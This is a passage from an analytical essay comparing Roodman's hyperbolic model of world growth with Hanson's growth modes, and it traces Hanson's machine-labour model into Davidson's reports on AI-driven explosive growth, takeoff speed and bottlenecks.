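Roodman, by contrast, names Hanson as an influence, along with Kremer. His post for Open Philanthropy, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, also credits Hanson as the first to study output rather than population over such a long period. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) calls Hanson's model "sui generis" and says that Kremer and the demographer Ronald Lee most influenced his own. Hanson seems to have influenced the question Roodman asked more than the equation he used to answer it.

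The core of that equation is

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

where Y is world output, s sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Dividing by Y gives a growth rate of sY^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential, as it is within one of Hanson's modes. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster and growth is hyperbolic.

If B = 0.5, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41, each time output doubles, so the next doubling takes only 1/1.41 = 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next ones take 71, 50, 35 and so on. These times add up to 100/(1 − 0.707), or about 341 years, so output doubles infinitely many times and reaches infinity at a finite date.

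Roodman explains the acceleration with a simple economy that reinvests its output in labour, capital, skills and technology. It starts with one unit of each and produces one unit a year. If people double everything except technology, output doubles, as if they had built a second copy of the economy. If they double technology too, every other input becomes twice as productive and output rises to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the next generation triples each input, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Technology speeds up growth in this way because everyone can use the same idea at once. Standard growth models don't produce this explosion because technology in them improves at a fixed rate, however rich the world becomes.

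History also has plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The term δY allows for steady depreciation, dW is a small random push at each moment, and σ sets the size of the pushes. Each push changes the level from which later growth starts, so early luck can bring the takeoff forward by thousands of years. In one of Roodman's simulated histories, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still has not exploded by AD 5000.

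Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and found B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019 output, the model gives a median explosion date of 2047, give or take 16 years. It gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

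Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast. He thinks the economy could soar, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, the simulated economy took off and then crashed to nothing.

### Where the model goes wrong

To test the model, Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and compared its forecast with what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to data that included the growth up to 1820. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

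The recent errors matter most for the forecast. Ignoring shocks and depreciation, an explosion in 2047 with B = 0.55 requires output growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Actual growth had averaged about 3.7 percent a year since 2000. On the same curve, output would have risen by about 69 percent between 2019 and 2026, compared with 23 to 32 percent at a growth rate of 3 to 4 percent a year.

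The predicted date also moves later as data are added. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median explosion date was 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047. The dates from earlier curves of this kind have already passed. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004, and von Foerster's population curve reached it on Friday 13 November 2026, long after population growth had fallen to about half its 1968 peak.

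### Modes or a single curve?

Hanson divides past economic growth into a few steady modes, whereas in Roodman's model growth has tended to accelerate all along, and the farming and industrial revolutions are small deviations from a single curve.

In Hanson's own comparison, his three-mode model fits much better than the hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7 percent against 10 percent. But his model has eight adjustable numbers: a starting size and a growth rate for each of the three modes, and two powers for the transitions. A plain hyperbola has two or three, and Roodman's model with shocks has four. Extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to existing data. Christiano has objected on these grounds that even if some version of the three-mode story is as likely as a single curve, any particular version is much less likely, because every extra number has to be right.

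A fairer test would be to fit both models to the data before each century, forecast that century, and see which model gave the actual outcome a higher probability. Some defenders of the single curve expect it to do better, but that is a guess. Hanson's refit to data up to 1900 and Roodman's series of forecasts are steps in this direction, but neither man tested the two models against each other.

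Both models also leave patterns in their errors. Roodman's errors come in runs, high in the nineteenth century and low recently, while Hanson's errors rise and fall in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. A good statistical model should leave errors that look random, so neither model fully describes the data. Roodman at least specified how the errors should behave, so he could measure how far his model fell short.

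The nineteenth century is the best evidence for Hanson's growth modes, and Roodman agrees that its growth broke with the past. Hanson's model implies a rise to a new speed followed by steady growth. The best evidence against modes may be Britain, where industry began. In Hanson's industrial mode, the economy doubles every 6.3 years, or grows about 12 percent a year. On one set of estimates, the British economy grew far more slowly than that, by about 2 percent a year from 1781 until the early twentieth century. From 1476 to 1781 it had grown by about 0.6 percent a year, which is already far above the rate of Hanson's farming mode. Hanson can answer that the new mode was at first only a small part of even the British economy, but this answer makes it hard to say what the mode was.

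AI Impacts ran into the same problem on a smaller scale with warships, where a hyperbola fit the past very well until just before it failed. The Royal Navy's largest ships made 17 separate jumps across two measures of size when compared with steady growth, but none when compared with a hyperbola. Even the Great Eastern, about 400 years ahead of steady growth, was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. But the hyperbola implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, and it apparently took some forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the Great Eastern.

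### Garfinkel's critique

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, doubts that the early data can show which pattern growth followed. Cold Takes cites his critique as the main challenge to the accelerating curve. Garfinkel tested and rejected the claim that growth was roughly proportional to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. He thinks we can't tell whether growth was speeding up much before the industrial revolution. He also doesn't think the evidence supports Hanson's clean exponentials. If growth was not hyperbolic, his best guess is that it was irregular within each era and stayed below some rough limit.

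The state of the data supports his claim. Roodman uses margins of error of 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Roodman's main source for population is Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

The figures for earlier periods are worse. Hanson's estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, and Roodman found that it doesn't follow from Weiss's own assumptions. Weiss assumed an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres and 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million people. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss said he supposed the paper contained an error. If the larger number were right, there would have been more people around 750,000 BC than in 10,000 BC, and Hanson's hunting mode would not be a period of growth.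 Roodman went back to the 1960 figures that Hanson had replaced, but didn't claim that they are good.

Roodman checked whether bad data could explain his result. When he raised or lowered the early figures, the projected date of the explosion stayed between 2043 and 2050. But he shifted all the early figures in the same direction, so the check barely tests for errors that differ from one date to the next, which could create or hide an acceleration.

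Roodman's main reply to Garfinkel is that the critique is too narrow. It addresses the case where the growth rate is proportional to output, which means B = 1, but any B above zero still sends output to infinity in finite time, and Roodman's own estimate is about 0.5. He accepts that growth may have come in bursts, and he thinks the best part of the critique is its radiocarbon evidence, which suggests that farming brought distinct accelerations in several regions. He adds that nobody has a simple theory of why such bursts would happen.

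Roodman also argues that growth through a series of modes would be no less explosive. If a mode that doubles output every two weeks lasts for nine doublings, about as many as the hunting mode did, it ends after 18 weeks. A further mode 150 times faster would last less than a day, and the one after that a few minutes. An endless series of modes would also reach infinity at a finite date. Hanson thought an infinite series unreasonable, but he saw its resemblance to a singularity. In March 2000 he announced a revision of his paper under the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, writing that he "basically" predicted a singularity within the next century.

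On Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky writes that the data fit accelerating growth reasonably well, though he is far from confident of it. If the growth-modes view turned out to be right, he would still expect a good chance of explosive growth this century, but his case would be somewhat weaker. Either way, he argues, nobody should treat the steady growth of the last two centuries as a law that AI would have to break. That modest conclusion holds up well. The agreement between the two forecasts supports an actual explosion less strongly, because both use much the same data and assume that whatever sped up growth before will do so again.

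### Why the shape matters for takeoff

The choice of model matters more for the speed of a takeoff. On a smooth hyperbola, each doubling takes 2^B times as long as the next. With B = 0.55 that ratio is 1.46, so a one-year doubling would follow one that took about a year and a half. Under Christiano's test for slow takeoff, the earlier doubling can take up to four times as long, so a smooth hyperbola passes whenever B is 2 or less. Hanson's next mode, with its doubling time of a few weeks, fails the test. Someone who expects a slow takeoff because of economic history is therefore relying on the hyperbola rather than on Hanson's modes.

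AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied Christiano's test to past growth, for doublings of any length, and found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC but had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The other exception probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, though the records are sparse. The industrial revolution was not an exception.

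This matches Hanson's finding that the switch to farming was sharp and the switch to industry gradual, but does little to confirm it, since both analyses rely on DeLong's estimates. If the early figures are roughly right, the world economy has gone through at least one fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, which took place over centuries.

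## Machines in place of workers: from Hanson's model to Tom Davidson's reports

Extrapolating past growth may suggest that another acceleration is coming, but it can't identify the cause. Hanson proposed machines that do human work, and in 1998 he built an economic model of what would happen if they arrived. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, studied that model closely for a 2021 report on AI and growth. Davidson used Hanson's equations more directly than Christiano or Roodman did, although the most dramatic part of his forecast comes from other economists.

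### Hanson's model of machine labour

Hanson began as something of a sceptic. In June 1998 he argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) that no single technology was likely to bring very fast growth. Production needs many inputs, and whichever improves most slowly holds back the rest. Even nearly free electricity would have only a minor effect at first, because consumers pay mostly for its delivery. Hanson challenged anyone who expected one technology to overcome this problem to explain how, in standard economic terms.

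That September he took up the challenge himself, announcing *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) on a mailing list. The later version, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which Davidson dates to 2001, starts from a textbook equation for output:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly each input affects output. If α, the exponent on labour, is 0.25, then 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent.

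Hanson's one unusual step is to split labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines capable enough to replace them. While computers are expensive, nobody buys machine workers, so U is zero. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors buy machine workers until they earn the same return as other computers. A human doing the same job can then earn no more than the machine, so wages fall as fast as computer prices.

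The same change raises growth. Write gA for the growth rate of technology, gH for that of the human population, and c for the rate at which computer prices fall. Steady growth in output is then

before machine workers: g = (gA + α gH + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

after machine workers: g = (gA + (α + γ)c) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson chose cautious values: exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for general capital and 0.02 for computers, with technology improving by 1 percent a year and population growing by 1.5 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, so c is about 0.35. The first formula gives growth of 0.0207/0.48, or 4.3 percent a year, so output doubles every 16 years. The second gives 0.104/0.23, or 45 percent, so output doubles every 18 months.

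The top of the fraction grows about fivefold, because the supply of labour now depends on falling computer prices instead of slow population growth. The bottom roughly halves, because extra output can now buy extra workers, who produce more output. Together, these changes make growth about ten times faster. If customers insisted on human service in some jobs, so that the exponent on human labour fell from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero, output would still double every 27 months.

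An 18-month doubling is far slower than the doubling every week or two that Hanson derived from past growth modes. It also changes the result of Christiano's test to a slow takeoff in this model's main case, because an economy that never doubles within a year can't do so before it has doubled over four years.

To make the change less abrupt, Hanson also modelled a range of jobs in which machines first take those where people have the smallest advantage. In one example, the human advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way along the range as it is one quarter of the way along. Machines then go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in four years, if computer prices keep halving every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year.

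The paper also mentions Hanson's median forecast, extrapolated from historical growth, that around 2025 the economy would begin doubling every one to two years. He considered the forecast very uncertain, and it has not come true.

### Workers that can be copied

These growth rates require the number of machine workers to rise as fast as employers' demand for them. Ems make that assumption easy to picture. An accurate enough simulation of a skilled person's brain could do any mental task the person could, and a company that wanted a thousand such workers could run a thousand copies. But U includes any machine that can do a human job, not only ems.

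Because machine workers are cheap to copy, their number grows faster than output, so the amount each can consume falls, much as Malthus expected for humans. Wages could drop below what a person needs to live if machines need less. People could still grow rich by owning a steady share of the capital, but someone who owned none would have only wages to live on.

One reader on the mailing list asked why Hanson had assumed that the machines would be slaves. Hanson replied that he hadn't, and that the results were the same either way. Whoever pays to create a machine worker has to get the money back from its earnings, but the machine could be free and repay the money as a debt. The reader also wondered whether minds would put up with thousands of copies of themselves, then conceded that employers would need only one willing mind to copy.

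Hanson later described an economy of ems at length in *The Age of Em* (2016). That year, Open Philanthropy gave George Mason University a grant for his research on how AI might develop. The grant shows that Davidson's future employer took Hanson's work seriously, but it is little evidence of where Davidson's own argument came from.

### What Davidson took from Hanson

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economics gave any strong reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI this century, such as Ajeya Cotra's. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) concluded that it does not. He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, and gives three arguments that it is plausible by 2100.

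On one account, growth sped up for thousands of years because more people had more ideas, ideas raised output, and higher output fed more people. This loop broke in developed countries around 1880, and growth stopped speeding up, because people there began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI systems that could replace workers would restore the loop, since higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. The break also explains why recent growth has fallen short of Roodman's curve, which assumes that the loop never broke.

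Another argument uses models that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the last century. Normally, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because eventually nobody is left to operate them. If machines can replace the operators too, the gains don't have to shrink, and many of these models then predict explosive growth.

Davidson's third argument is for people who trust none of these models. Growth has increased greatly in the past, and if we don't know why, we can't rule out another such increase.

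Hanson appears in the second and third arguments. In a footnote, Davidson lists Hanson's machine-intelligence paper among the three papers "studied most closely", along with a literature review. An appendix then presents a cautious model "inspired by Hanson (2001)":

Y = (AK)^α L^β W^(1−α−β)

W is something nobody can make more of, such as land, and A now improves only capital. If machines take over a fraction f of human work, steady growth becomes

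g = (α + fβ)gA / (1 − α − fβ)

If α is 0.4, β is 0.5 and technology improves by 2 percent a year, output grows by 1.3 percent a year with no further automation. Automating half of human work raises growth to 3.7 percent, and automating all of it raises growth to 18 percent, so most of the gain comes from the second half. Even 18 percent is below Davidson's threshold. Hanson's own figure is higher mainly because his machines improve as fast as computers.

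Growth in this model jumps to a new rate and stays there. Davidson notes that in all the other models in the appendix, full automation makes growth keep accelerating, given plausible numbers. Hanson's contribution therefore leads to something like a new growth mode. For the models with runaway growth, in which the economy also produces its own technology, Davidson relies on Michael Kremer, Charles Jones and others.

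Hanson's work on growth modes plays a smaller role. Davidson uses it as an example of the view that growth rises in steps, and warns that at most three past steps are too few to predict the next one. But someone who accepts this view has no good reason to think the steps have ended, so it supports the argument from ignorance. Davidson puts more weight on the feedback between people and ideas.

In the report's conclusion, Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10 percent, though elsewhere in the report he puts it at about 30 percent. He thought it more than 30 percent likely that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and more than one third likely that explosive growth would follow if it did. Economists in the survey he consulted were much more doubtful, and all were at least 90 percent sure that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year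 on average until 2100. But the survey didn't mention advanced AI, and it gave them growth figures only from 1900 on.

### How fast automation spreads

In 2023 Davidson turned from whether explosive growth is possible to how quickly AI might take over mental work. His report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could do all of them. Davidson guessed that getting from the first point to the second would take about 10,000 times more "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

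Human investment would supply some of that increase. AI would supply more by doing a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, which would lead to better AI sooner. That better AI could then do more of the research. The median result was a takeoff of about three years.

This is close to Hanson's example of machines going from a quarter of jobs to three quarters in four years. Both models treat automation task by task, but other economists had also taken that approach. In Hanson's model, computers get cheaper on a fixed schedule however many machines are at work, whereas in Davidson's they improve faster because AI helps to improve them, which is the feedback Yudkowsky had stressed in 2008.

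### When AI does the research

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed both Hanson's model and Davidson's 2021 report in their review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be confident of it. They found most of the usual arguments unlikely to settle the matter, and left open questions that include how strictly governments will regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks will slow production, and how fast automation could happen. The review is a useful check on Davidson, but not a fully independent one, because Open Philanthropy supported it and Davidson commented on it.

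Whether automated research leads to explosive growth depends on a race. More research brings more technology, but each new idea is harder to find than the last. Davidson's 2021 report includes a model in which growth keeps accelerating if

β / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

In this formula, α is capital's exponent in producing goods, β is its exponent in research, and φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. The left side is the strength of a loop in which output pays for machines, machines do research, and research raises output. The right side measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. American data suggest a φ of about −2, so the right side is about 3.

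With α and β both at 0.4, roughly capital's present share of income, the left side is only 0.67. If machines did all the work and a tenth of the total weight stayed with fixed resources, both exponents would be 0.9 and the left side would be 9. The tipping point is 0.75, so in this model growth could stay ordinary through a great deal of automation before runaway growth began.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to an economy with many kinds of research. Better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output funds more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of these two feedback loops is greater than the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

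They then ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, in which fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. In the literature review that Davidson had relied on in 2021, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research might not transform growth by itself, whereas automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. Korinek is an author of both papers. They don't contradict each other, because the simulation also automates some production and uses particular assumed numbers, but they do show how much the effect on growth depends on the links between sectors.

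In a summary for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Yudkowsky relied on the same idea in the 2008 debate. The 2026 paper thus uses economic methods like Hanson's to study the kind of feedback Hanson had doubted, although the feedback loops it studies run through the whole economy rather than a single project.

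### Do the results depend on exact numbers?

Small changes to these models can have large effects. If all of Hanson's exponents are a fifth higher, output doubles in under six months instead of 18. In another version Hanson tried, where technology improves with experience, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth accelerates without limit.

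Hanson left this version out of his main estimate. He explained on the mailing list that models which generate their own technological progress can produce a wider range of growth rates, and that economists agree less about how to build them.

Critics can make a similar complaint about simpler models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* describes one in which the exponent on capital is exactly 1, so that accumulating capital can sustain growth forever. Growth from this source would fade if the exponent were slightly below 1, and output would reach infinity at a finite date if it were slightly above 1.

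Davidson answers the charge that explosive growth would take a coincidence by pointing out that steady growth needs an exact value, whereas explosive growth only needs the loops to be stronger than some threshold. The economist Robert Solow joked that only someone who believed in the tooth fairy would count on getting that exact value. Davidson's answer is a good one, but it doesn't help estimate how fast growth would be, and the figures of 18 months and six years both depend on uncertain numbers.

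### Tasks that hold back the rest

The objection Hanson raised in June 1998 has become the most important one. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) put it in terms of tasks, writing that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." Charles Jones draws on the same idea when he compares the economy to a chain with weak links.

Hanson's model includes jobs that only people can do, yet the way his equation combines jobs means that growth barely slows. If an economy has two equally important tasks and machines become 100 times better at one of them, output rises tenfold in an equation like Hanson's, and it can rise without limit as the machines improve. If the tasks depend on each other more strongly (an elasticity of substitution of one half), output can never more than double, however good the machines get. So Hanson's 27-month doubling doesn't really answer the bottleneck objection,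 because it relies on the assumption that enough of everything else can make up for the work that machines can't do.

Davidson offers better replies. People might redesign their work to avoid the slow tasks, and AI might help automate them. Growth could also accelerate for a long time without full automation, if machines took over half of all tasks one year, then 80 percent, then 95 percent. Even if a few tasks, such as caring for the sick, always required people, output of everything else might grow explosively until spending on carers made up most of the economy. The 2026 paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation of tasks advances fast enough. Whether it will is hard to check in advance, and was one of the questions Erdil and Besiroglu had left open.

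### Slow adoption

Even if machines could do all the work, companies and governments might be slow to let them. Hanson wrote in 1998 that the world takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. Davidson adds other reasons for delay: regulation, the time needed to mine and transport materials, experiments that can't be hurried, and people's need to adjust.

Davidson counters that removing obstacles would bring huge rewards and that one country doing so would be enough. China's economy has already grown by almost 10 percent a year for decades, and some businesses grow by 30 percent.

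One fast-growing country might eventually be enough to raise world growth to 30 percent. If a country with 5 percent of world output grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent, it would take about 13 years to reach half of world output, and world growth would then still be only about 16 percent. Davidson thought there was less than a 50 percent chance that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30 percent, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

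Economic statistics should give some warning of explosive growth. The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of it in American data up to 2014, using seven tests. Five showed no movement toward it, and the other two suggested a date around 2100. Partly for this reason, Davidson doubted in 2021 that explosive growth would come before about 2040. The six years in the 2026 simulation don't necessarily conflict with that judgement, because the simulation assumes that AI has already taken over software research.
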